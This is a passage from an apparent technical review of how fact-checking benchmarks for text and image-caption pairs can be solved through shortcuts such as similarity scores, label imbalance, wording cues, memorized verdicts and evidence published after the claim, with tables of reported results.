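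Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested this systematically in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They took true claims about numbers, each with gold evidence, and altered the number in six ways, so that the correct label for every altered claim was "false". In their example, the American unemployment rate in February 2020 changes from "3.5%" to "six percent", while the evidence still gives 3.5 percent.

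| Model | Accuracy on the original true claims | Accuracy on the altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on original claims | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on original and altered claims | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no fine-tuning | 78.1% | 74.0% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary data made Qwen3-8B better on ordinary claims but almost always wrong on altered ones. This result is consistent with matching on shared words, which Aarnes and Setty describe as an easy mistake in this setting. It is equally consistent with predicting the verdict from the evidence alone, because the evidence stays the same when the claim changes, so the model would keep answering "true". The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases the model ignores the number in the claim.

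Two of the six alterations account for most of the errors behind GPT-5.4 Pro's 74.0%. It was right on 39% of the claims with an inverted value and on 17% of those with the number replaced by "#" symbols. Aarnes and Setty count the claims with hidden numbers as false, but they are closer to claims that nobody can check, and the task offered no NEI label. On the other four alterations, which put a wrong number or range into the claim, GPT-5.4 Pro was right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% on the original true claims. It therefore leaned towards "false", the opposite of what the overlap rule would produce.

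Low similarity can also mislead models. Zhang took correct summaries of scientific sentences and converted a quantity in each to an equivalent form, such as 95 °C to 368.15 K. A language model fine-tuned on the task accepted only 36.5% of the rewritten summaries. In 99 of its 115 errors, it treated the new number as having the wrong order of magnitude. Adding such conversions to the training data raised its accuracy on them to 98.2%. In a simpler example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the claim gives the boiling point of water as 100C and the document gives it as 212F. MiniCheck-7B, a language model built for fact-checking, classified the claim as unsupported.

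In biomedical text, a faithful paraphrase may use different terms, and an invented sentence may use all the right ones. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which evaluates language models that write their own evidence for biomedical claims, therefore uses word overlap only to catch gross failures, such as empty or copied evidence, and advises against using it to rank systems.

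## Similarity scores as the whole detector for images and captions

A similarity baseline did as well as most of the specialised systems of its time at judging whether a photograph belongs with its caption, a task related to fact verification. A typical false example pairs a genuine photograph with a caption from elsewhere, which researchers call *out-of-context* misinformation. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), professional fact-checkers handle more of it than of any other kind of visual misinformation. Looking for signs of editing doesn't help because the photograph is unaltered, so fact-checkers and many automatic detectors search the web for where it came from.

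### How NewsCLIPpings makes false pairs

Many researchers train and test their detectors on a dataset that Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, built from captioned news photographs published by the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. For each caption, a program chose a substitute photograph from the same collection in one of four ways:

- the photograph that best matches the caption according to CLIP, a model trained to give similar vectors to images and texts that belong together
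- the photograph that belongs to the most similar caption
- a photograph of a person named in the caption, taken in a different setting
- a photograph of the same kind of scene.

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami, the substitutes included a flood in New York and a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed. The original and the substitute had to be at least 30 days apart. Except in the third method, their captions could not share any names, which made it unlikely that a "false" pair was accidentally true.

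The version that most later papers use has 42,680 true pairs and 42,680 false ones. Each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a substitute, so a model given only the captions can do no better than chance. A model given only the photographs scored 52.9%. Crowd workers who judged 200 pairs without a search engine were right 65.6% of the time. They accepted 96.2% of the true pairs but caught only 35.0% of the false ones.

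Luo and colleagues also tried to remove similarity as a clue. In their first version, CLIP tended to score the true photograph higher than the substitute for similarity to the caption. They discarded the pairs where the true photograph led by the most until the substitute scored at least as high in half of the remaining pairs, so the version of CLIP they used picks the true photograph exactly half the time.

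### MUSE

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, tested how well a detector could do with similarity scores and nothing else. Their baseline is called MUSE, short for "multimodal similarities", and works in four steps:

1. It takes the results of two Google searches for each pair, which Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues had run in 2022. One search used the photograph to find text, mostly page titles and captions. The other used the caption to find images.
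2. It keeps one result from each search, namely the image most similar to the photograph and the text most similar to the caption.
3. It converts the photograph, the caption, the retrieved image and the retrieved text into CLIP vectors. Four items make six pairs, and MUSE computes the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) of each pair.
4. It gives the six numbers to an ordinary classifier, which learns from labelled examples which combinations go with true pairs.

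MUSE gives its classifier only similarity scores, not the photograph, caption or evidence. It labelled 90.0% of the NewsCLIPpings test pairs correctly with a small neural network as the classifier, 90.2% with a random forest and 88.4% with a single decision tree. The strongest earlier system, RED-DOT, scored 90.3% with a far larger network that also learns to judge which evidence is relevant. SNIFFER, which adapts a large language model to the task, scored 88.4%.

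A random forest using only the similarity between photograph and caption, with no web evidence, reached 80.7% accuracy, about 15 points above the crowd workers and close to the 81.7% that RED-DOT reached without evidence. The random forest kept its high accuracy when trained on 1% of the training data, or 710 pairs, so the pattern it learned must be simple.

### Why six numbers are enough

Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained the small network on each similarity separately, and they give the median values for three of the six.

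| Similarity between | Median, true pairs | Median, false pairs | Accuracy with this score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | 0.27 | 0.19 | 80.7% |
| Photograph and retrieved image | 0.91 | 0.69 | 79.9% |
| Caption and retrieved text | 0.63 | 0.32 | 71.8% |
| Retrieved image and retrieved text | not given | not given | 68.7% |
| Caption and retrieved image | not given | not given | 55.5% |
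| Photograph and retrieved text | not given | not given | 54.0% |

The second and third rows are high for true pairs because all of those pairs appeared on the sites of four large news outlets, which search engines cover well. A search for the caption therefore often finds the original article or a closely related one, with the same photograph. A search for the photograph likewise finds the original caption or something close to it. For a false pair, the caption search returns images of one event and the photograph search returns text about another, so both similarities are lower.

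The last two rows are near chance for a related reason. Each compares a search query with its own results, which will resemble the query whether or not the photograph and caption belong together.

The first row is harder to explain, since Luo and colleagues had filtered the dataset to remove this difference. But they filtered with a small version of CLIP, and the larger version used in MUSE could probably still tell many of the pairs apart. With the small version, MUSE's accuracy using all six scores was 85.4%.

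MUSE's approach is partly sound, because fact-checkers also look for where a photograph first appeared, and finding a quite different caption there is good evidence of misuse. But NewsCLIPpings makes this unusually easy, because the original is on a major news site and the true caption is the publisher's own wording. People who share photographs on social media usually write their own captions. The dataset also contains only one kind of falsehood, in which the caption is about a different event.

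### Miscaptioned photographs in VERITE

A caption can also describe the right photograph but still be false, for instance by giving the wrong date. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) had already built a test set, *VERITE*, that includes such cases. They wanted it to replace COSMOS, an earlier benchmark on which one of their models scored 72.6% when given only the caption, while a version also given the image scored 61.8%.

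VERITE has 1,000 pairs based on 338 fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters. In one of them, the photograph shows a railway bridge that has collapsed into water. Three pairs come from it:

- *True*: the photograph with its correct caption, which places the collapse in the Murmansk region of Russia in June 2020.
- *Miscaptioned*: the same photograph with the false claim that the bridge collapsed in 2022 during the war between Russia and Ukraine.
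- *Out-of-context*: the correct caption with a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge in Chile.

The full set has 338 true, 338 miscaptioned and 324 out-of-context pairs. The researchers removed words such as "allegedly" and rewrote the true and false captions in the same style. Each photograph from a fact-check appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, so a detector cannot tell true pairs from miscaptioned ones by the image alone.

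After training on NewsCLIPpings, MUSE distinguished true from out-of-context pairs in VERITE with 80.5% accuracy. Its accuracy on true and miscaptioned pairs was 51.2%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. It flagged 42 of the 338 miscaptioned pairs (12.4%) and wrongly flagged 34 of the 338 true pairs (10.1%), so a false caption hardly raised the chance that a pair would be flagged.

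The median similarities explain the failure:

| VERITE pairs | Photograph and caption | Photograph and retrieved image | Caption and retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Out-of-context | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

On the first two measures, miscaptioned pairs score almost the same as true ones. The false caption of the bridge photograph still describes a collapsed railway bridge, so changing the date and cause barely affects its similarity to the image. CLIP is generally poor at detecting such changes. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compared CLIP's scores for correct captions with its scores for the same captions with a false detail added. On one set of photographs, the correct caption scored higher only 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

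On the third measure, the miscaptioned pairs score higher than the true ones, the reverse of the pattern in NewsCLIPpings. This is probably because the false captions had spread with the photographs, so a search for a photograph finds pages that repeat or debunk its false caption. A classifier trained on VERITE could learn this reversed pattern and score better, but it would be using another shortcut, much like the leaked rulings in text datasets.

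Papadopoulos and colleagues' larger model, AITR, fails in the same way. It is a Transformer that receives the six similarities together with the CLIP vectors of all four items. It scored 93.3% on NewsCLIPpings, higher than any earlier system, but only 51.8% on VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, and it caught 13.0% of the miscaptioned ones. (One of these figures must be slightly off, since AITR accepted 92.3% of the true pairs, and 92.3% and 13.0% average to 52.7%.) Unlike MUSE, AITR received more than similarity scores, but it could not have learned to recognize miscaptioned photographs from NewsCLIPpings, which contains none.

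The 2024 paper recommends that researchers test on annotated benchmarks such as VERITE as well as automatically generated pairs, and show that their detectors respond to factual errors. It also recommends counting miscaptioned photographs as out-of-context misinformation and adding such cases, with evidence, to the training data. It warns about leaked evidence too.

### What later benchmarks and detectors did

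In *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) used LLaVA, an open model that processes both images and text, to write false captions for the true photographs in NewsCLIPpings. They left out web evidence because of leaks and shortcuts. Their best model trained on these captions reached 66.0% on VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, and AITR trained on the same data reached 62.9%. Training on the generated captions helped, but the best model still got about a third of the pairs wrong. Models that did better on the generated captions did slightly worse on VERITE, so generated test data was a poor guide to performance on real cases.

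In 2026 the group published X-POSE, a dataset of 5,704 posts from the social network X. Its labels come from Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write and rate. The paper, *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026), argues that other recent benchmarks, such as VeriTaS, use claims that fact-checkers have already tidied up. It reports MUSE as a baseline, this time trained on X-POSE itself:

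| Macro-F1 on X-POSE | Random split, all evidence | Later posts, only evidence older than the post |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 53.4 | 49.4 |
| AITR | 58.5 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| TRENT, the paper's new detector | 63.1 | 60.1 |

The paper takes MUSE's near-random score as a sign that X-POSE avoids the retrieval shortcuts of NewsCLIPpings. That is probably right, but noisy labels also lower every system's score. On the 120 test posts where at least 90% of raters found the note helpful, TRENT scored 70.8 and MUSE 57.3. TRENT scored 59.2 without any web evidence, so that evidence matters less than one might expect.

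The same paper reports that removing the six similarities lowers AITR's accuracy from 93.3% to 89.4% on NewsCLIPpings and from 81.0% to 71.0% on VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs. The paper separates MUSE and the full AITR from the other systems in its comparison because these two rely on shortcuts. MUSE still scores 80.5% on VERITE, higher than all eight other systems, including TRENT at 79.6% and MAD-Sherlock, which uses GPT-4o, at 79.5%.

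*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) also includes MUSE in a comparison on three benchmarks. The third, XFacta, contains manipulated images and misleading text as well as mismatched pairs.

| Accuracy | Constant guess | MUSE | Ni's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings (Ni's own split) | 50.0% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| VERITE, all 1,000 pairs | 66.2% | 67.5% | 77.4% |
| XFacta | 50.0% | 71.2% | 86.4% |

The new detector leads MUSE by 5 points on NewsCLIPpings, 10 on VERITE and 15 on XFacta, so a specialised system helps least on the dataset that most papers use. On VERITE, MUSE is barely more accurate than always answering "misleading". However, Ni merges the miscaptioned and out-of-context pairs into one class, so the results do not show how many miscaptioned photographs the new detector catches.

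*E-FreeM2* (2025) evaluates its detector only on the balanced test set of NewsCLIPpings, and *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) uses the same dataset with evidence from the same 2022 searches. *RW-Post* (2025) takes a more promising approach to miscaptioned photographs. Its system prompts a model to compare the dates, places and people in the claim with those in the text found alongside the image, details that an overall similarity score misses.

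New benchmarks can also bring new shortcuts. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) pairs each of 545 photographs, mostly from Nepali fact-checks, with one true and one false caption. As intended, models that saw only the photographs did no better than chance. But 97.8% of the true captions end in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, against 10.8% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used only punctuation and similar style features had a macro-F1 of 92.5, while a model based on CLIP similarity had 69.0. The best model using both photograph and caption scored 94.6, and replacing its test photographs with black images changed at most one of its 228 predictions. Khatiwada recommends that every out-of-context benchmark report baselines for the caption's text and style.

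## Verdicts that a language model already remembers

Most of the claim-only models described so far learned from thousands of labelled claims, so a high score mainly reflects the dataset's wording. A large language model usually gets a prompt and no training on the dataset. It may label a claim correctly without evidence because the claim sounds false, because the model remembers the facts or even the published fact-check from its training text, or because it tends to answer "false" to everything, which raises its score on a dataset full of false claims. Better-written claims would remove the wording cues, newer claims would prevent recall, and equal label shares would remove the advantage of always answering "false".

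### What a no-evidence score contains

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models a claim alone and then the same claim with its gold evidence. The accuracy of the two largest models was:

| Dataset | Qwen3-32B, claim only | Qwen3-32B, gold evidence | Llama-3.1-70B, claim only | Llama-3.1-70B, gold evidence |
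|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On ClimateFEVER the evidence adds only 1 to 3 points, but this may not mean that the models already knew a lot about the climate. The published recall figures imply that about 72% of the claims have the same label, so a constant guess would score 0.72, which is exactly what the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored without evidence. On FEVEROUS, where the researchers sampled the two labels equally, Llama-3.1-70B recognized 91% of the refuted claims and 34% of the supported ones, so it must have answered "refuted" more than three quarters of the time.

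The habit is even clearer in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026), whose claims come from OECD statistics that few people would know by heart. When the researchers hid the number in a claim, Qwen3-30B-A3B filled in the exact figure 2% of the time. When they asked whether claims were true or false, it answered "false" to 89% of them. It correctly labeled 91% of the false claims but only 13% of the true ones, for an accuracy of 49%, slightly worse than always answering "true". With the same two rates on a set like AVeriTeC, where about 68% of the supported or refuted claims are refuted, it would score about 66% even if it had memorized almost none of the relevant facts.

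### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan tried to detect memorization on AVeriTeC itself. They asked Qwen3-14B, whose training text covers the period of the claims, to judge each claim from its own knowledge. Then they replaced details such as people's names, places, nationalities and dates with placeholders and asked again. The software that looked for these details found none in 241 of the 2,795 supported or refuted claims, which left 2,554.

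| Qwen3-14B without evidence | Original claims | Names masked | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall on supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall on refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Masking lowered the model's accuracy by only 3 points, although the model recognized less than a third as many supported claims as before. The overall drop was small because the labels are skewed, with 819 supported claims and 1,735 refuted ones. The model lost about 238 correct answers on the supported claims and gained about 158 on the refuted ones, a net loss of 80 out of 2,554. With equal label shares, its accuracy would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.53. Its share of "false" answers rose from 76% to 92%, which is why its accuracy matched that of always answering "false".

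A masked claim is also harder for anyone to judge. In one of the paper's examples, "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", the software mistook the disease for a person, so the masked version became a claim that some place has developed a vaccine to fight somebody. The model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which seems reasonable given the masked wording.

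To see how much of the drop comes from lost information, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL. Its training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it can't have memorized how those turned out. Masking had the opposite effect on it, raising its recall on supported claims from 0.394 to 0.686. In phi-4, a recent model from a different developer, recall fell from 0.277 to 0.039, as it had in Qwen3-14B. Masking therefore does not push every model towards "false". But GPT-2-XL is a weak control, because its accuracy on the original claims was only 0.606, lower than always answering "refuted", so it had little skill even before masking. It also lacks much of the general knowledge that a modern model has, apart from any memory of the outcomes.

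Comparing true claims with false ones is more informative. If masking only made a model more likely to output "false", its probability of "true" would fall by about the same amount on both.

| Fall in the probability of "true" after masking | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.279 | 0.089 | 0.190 |
| phi-4 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| GPT-2-XL | −0.087 | −0.096 | 0.009 |

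The last column shows how much masking narrowed the gap between a model's average probabilities for true and false claims. For the two recent models, much of the ability to tell true claims from false ones depended on the names. Lu and Setiawan attribute this mostly to remembered outcomes, which is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out general knowledge. For example, a model could accept another of their example claims, that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, because it remembers the campaign or because it knows what he is like.

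They also tried to remove the outcome information. They trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal representation of each claim and its evidence, and had another model summarize how each story turned out. They measured leakage as the share of variance in that summary that the classifier's representation explains beyond what the evidence explains. Shrinking the representation from eight numbers to two reduced leakage from 0.168 to 0.046 and macro-F1 from 0.607 to 0.577. Penalizing leakage during training was less efficient. Even the eight-number classifier was weak, since guessing scores about 0.5, and it did slightly better without any evidence (0.626).

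### Evidence published after the claim

The evidence can also contain information from after the claim. AVeriTeC's annotators used a search tool limited to pages from before the claim, but the dataset records a page's archive date, not its publication date. Lu and Setiawan used web addresses and page metadata to try to date all 5,565 pieces of evidence for the supported and refuted claims. They found a trustworthy date for 2,232, and 419 of those dates were later than the claim.

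They then gave Qwen3-14B the five pieces of evidence most similar to each claim. In one condition they chose from the whole dataset, and in the other only from evidence they could date to before the claim.

| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no evidence known to be earlier | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| With some evidence known to be earlier | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
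| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Most of the 6.3 points come from claims for which the model had no evidence to read in the stricter condition, so their gain combines hindsight with the ordinary benefit of having evidence. For the other claims, the paper treats the 3.1 points as an upper bound on true hindsight, because the filter also removed old evidence that nobody could date. This bound applies to only 46% of the claims and comes to 1.4 points when averaged over all claims. Some of the 9.0 points may also be hindsight.

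The dating of evidence is the weak part of the experiment. The filter removed 68% of the evidence that the model would otherwise have received: only 7.7% had a trustworthy date after the claim, 40% had only a late archive timestamp, and 20% had no date. A page archived in 2022 could have been online for years, so the filter may have removed evidence that existed before the claim. It could also have kept information from after the claim, because the researchers read live pages where they could, and a page published before the claim may have changed since. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand.

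On QuanTemp++, the unfiltered evidence added just 0.05 points because the searches that collected it were already limited by date. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) report in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* that they added a "before:" date limit to every search query. As a result, about 91% of the evidence also passed Lu and Setiawan's filter, and 70% of the claims kept the same five pieces, so the two conditions were almost identical.

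Such date limits are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The causes included later updates to old pages and wrong date metadata. Lu and Setiawan took most of their QuanTemp++ dates from web addresses and search snippets, so they would probably miss many such pages, and QuanTemp++ may contain more hindsight than their comparison could detect.

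### Claims newer than the training data

A model can't remember the verdict on a claim first made after its training data ended, but tests on such claims give conflicting results. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before its cutoff to 48.74% on later ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports a rise from 72.57% to 80.45% for the same model, and suggests that many new claims are about old events. A change in label shares before and after the cutoff could also raise or lower the scores.

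Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, also found a drop in performance after the models' cutoffs. They add new claims to the benchmark every quarter so that it includes claims the models have not memorized.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested how new recently fact-checked claims are to language models. They collected 901 English claims from fact-checks published between October and December 2025 and had six models write a fact-check of each from memory. They flagged a claim as contaminated if the evidence in the model's article closely matched the evidence in the professional one on all three of their similarity measures. Depending on the model, they flagged 17.09% to 29.30% of the claims. One flagged claim was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so a walrus could sleep, which the BBC had reported in 2022. Another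 was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. No model could have memorized a verdict on that claim, but a model could have rejected it by knowing that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

The six models then checked the claims with web search, and all of them scored higher on the flagged claims, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1. He and colleagues attribute the gap to contamination, but part of it may arise because well-documented old stories are also easier to look up.

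Only 154 claims were clean for every model on every measure, and 105 of them are refuted. Always answering "refuted" would be 68.2% accurate on these claims, while the most accurate of the six models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, reached 63.6%. All six models beat that baseline on macro-F1, scoring 39% to 56% against its 27%. Only 19 of the claims are supported, so the ranking of the models means little.

New claims can also have wording cues. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,992 claims made from 2025 Community Notes. The false claims are assertions from the posts that the notes correct, and the true ones are assertions that the notes support. Without any evidence, Aya-Expanse-32B, a model from 2024, had a macro-F1 of 69.9 on the most recent claims. It can't have remembered the events, so it must have used older background knowledge, a difference in style between the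 true and false claims, or both. Evidence still helped a lot, as web search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68.0 to 78.1 and Grok 4.3 from 53.9 to 83.8.

A stricter approach is to ask about facts whose values changed after the cutoff. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses changes after 16 February 2026 and excludes any announced before 1 February. GPT-5.6 Luna still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching.

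### Memory as a resource

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, treat remembered knowledge as useful. A model that judges claims from memory needs no search, so bad search results can't affect its verdicts. Their method, INTRA, uses the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing the claim. At each middle layer, INTRA takes a weighted average of the vectors for the claim's tokens, and a simple classifier turns this average into a probability that the claim is true. A regression then combines the probabilities from these layers.

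They trained INTRA on claims made from one question-answering dataset and tested it on nine datasets. They report ROC-AUC, under which a general leaning towards "false" neither helps nor hurts. The scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Average over nine datasets | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 74.7 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA | 77.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked with search results | 77.7 | 74.4 |
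| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 84.0 | 76.7 |

INTRA ties with search on average and takes about 0.06 seconds per claim instead of 0.95. However, datasets made up of simple template sentences inflate its average. For example, it scores 99.0 on which country a city is in. On AVeriTeC, which is closest to real fact-checking, it is 8 points behind search. GPT-4.1 without search beats the smaller model with search on that dataset. The AVeriTeC claims date from October 2020 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 would do on new claims.

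### Training a model to depend on its evidence

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test whether a model drops its verdict when they remove the evidence for it. The model labels a claim and cites the sentences that justify the label. They then delete those sentences and ask again, four times. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" (NEI). The researchers measure how much of its original accuracy the model keeps after each deletion, so a lower score is better. They exclude claims whose correct label was already NEI before any deletion.

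The proposed remedy, REAL, trains a model on two versions of each example. The model should give the usual label and its evidence when it sees the full document, and answer NEI when the gold evidence has been removed. Because FEVER's annotators missed some valid evidence, three language models first voted on which other sentences to add to the gold set.

| Results on FEVER | Label accuracy | Accuracy kept after one deletion | Accuracy kept after four |
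|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate, but the evidence then made almost no difference to its answers. Deng and colleagues attribute this to remembered knowledge. However, the model was trained only on supported and refuted claims, so it saw no examples of NEI. It could also have relied on the wording of FEVER's claims, since Thorne and Vlachos scored 79% on the same two labels from the claims alone.

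REAL's near-perfect result on FEVER is partly due to training for the test, but the result also carried over to three datasets that REAL had not trained on, where it kept only 4% to 8% of its accuracy after one deletion. REAL's label accuracy on Climate-FEVER was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, at 74.9% compared with 84.5%. Some of the lost points may have been correct guesses from memory.

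A model that always follows its evidence will also follow false evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested seven models on cases where memory and evidence disagree. They showed a model evidence that GPT-4o had falsified when its verdict from memory was right, and correct evidence when that verdict was wrong. They counted a model as sure of a verdict if it gave the same one in every repeated run. DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of the correct verdicts it had been sure of and corrected 41% of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B, both figures were about 30%.

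Sun and colleagues count a model as successful when it keeps a correct verdict despite false evidence. Under FEVER's rules, the same verdict would be an error, because the labels are based on the evidence. Whether relying on memory is a fault therefore depends on whether the system should report what is in its sources or what is true.

### Baselines for a language model

In either case, an evaluation has to show how much of the score came from memory. That takes four reference scores alongside the score with evidence:

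- *Majority label.* Evaluators need to recompute it for every subset, since filtering out old or contaminated claims can change the label shares.
- *No evidence.* The prompt should be as close as possible to the one used with evidence. Qwen3-14B scored 71.0% without evidence when Lu and Setiawan asked for "True" or "False" and 75.3% when they asked for "Supported" or "Refuted", on largely the same claims. That difference is bigger than the 3.2 points that masking took away.
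- *Masked names.* This score needs recall for each label beside it, because accuracy alone hid the collapse on AVeriTeC.
- *Claims newer than the training data.* The model should get these with and without evidence, and the evidence should date from before the claim.

Lu and Setiawan know of no dataset that combines claims newer than the model with dated evidence, so someone would have to collect one.

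## What a baseline's score does and does not show

Each baseline described so far supports an argument of the same form:

1. A predictor that never sees the evidence cannot tell whether the evidence supports the claim.
2. That predictor labels, say, 62% of a dataset's claims correctly.
3. So a system can label 62% of these claims correctly without telling whether the evidence supports them, and a score of 62% does not by itself show that it can.

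The argument also works if the predictor lacks the claim, or both the claim and the evidence. Its conclusion is about the dataset, so it applies to every system tested on it, and it holds whether the predictor got its score from wording, label shares or remembered facts. But it does not show what any particular system does. A system that reads both texts may get the same claims right by using the baseline's shortcut or by comparing the texts properly.

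### Models that could ignore the evidence but don't

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested how often a model uses an available shortcut. They used SNLI, a textual entailment dataset in which each example pairs an image caption (the premise) with a sentence that a crowd worker wrote about it (the hypothesis). The label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. A RoBERTa model that read only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and one that read both texts was right 91%.

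One study picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise has her walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts it. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails it. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and get most of the new examples wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73% accuracy on 300 such edits, and about 75% on 300 more from a related dataset. The paper describes these scores as consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa scored only 42% on edits that turned a neutral pair into an entailment.

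Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that such baselines are "agnostic warning signs". That is correct, but it doesn't mean that models usually read both texts. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on more models and ten datasets. They replaced one text with the corresponding text from a random other example, which almost always makes the two unrelated, and counted how often the model dropped its verdict. (They left out SNLI because its captions are so alike that random pairs were truly neutral only 70% of the time.)

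A high baseline score doesn't predict whether a model trained on both texts will use the shortcut. On MNLI, an entailment dataset with more varied sources, a hypothesis-only model reached 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the same label. The models trained on both texts dropped their verdicts only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD2.0, a question-answering dataset, a question-only model scored 98.5%, yet the models trained on both texts dropped their answers at least 97% of the time.

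The full model's accuracy doesn't predict how often it drops its verdict either. A T5 model trained on MNLI scored 89.3% and dropped its verdict 71.5% of the time. When its training also included randomly paired texts labelled neutral, it still scored 89.3% but dropped its verdict 99.7% of the time.

### Cues that no baseline sees

A low baseline score can also mislead, because a cue may lie in the combination of the two texts. Suppose a dataset has 400 claims about dated events, and every text writes its dates either as "4 July" or as "July 4". The counts are invented:

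| Date style in the claim | Date style in the evidence | Supported claims | Refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | 4 July | 100 | 0 |
| July 4 | July 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 July | July 4 | 0 | 100 |
| July 4 | 4 July | 0 | 100 |

Half the claims in each date style are supported, so a claim's style doesn't predict its label, and neither does the style of its evidence. The two styles use the same words, so word overlap doesn't predict the label either. If the texts contain no other cues, the majority-label, claim-only, evidence-only and overlap baselines all score 50%. But the rule "supported if the styles match" scores 100% without comparing any dates. A dataset could end up like this if its writers copied the supported claims from the evidence and took the refuted ones from newspapers in a country that uses the other style.

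*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) uses the same construction with three labels, putting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The paper also reports a milder case in real data. A BERT model that read only SNLI's hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which the paper describes as solving 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. For instance, the noun "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction; children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it.

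Each baseline therefore tests for one kind of shortcut, and nobody can list every possible shortcut. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, excludes answer options that a group of simple classifiers could identify as wrong. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best score on SWAG nevertheless rose from 59% to 86% once BERT appeared. The paper also shows how balancing single words can fail, using a small training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorize the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive.

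### Regularities that hold outside the dataset

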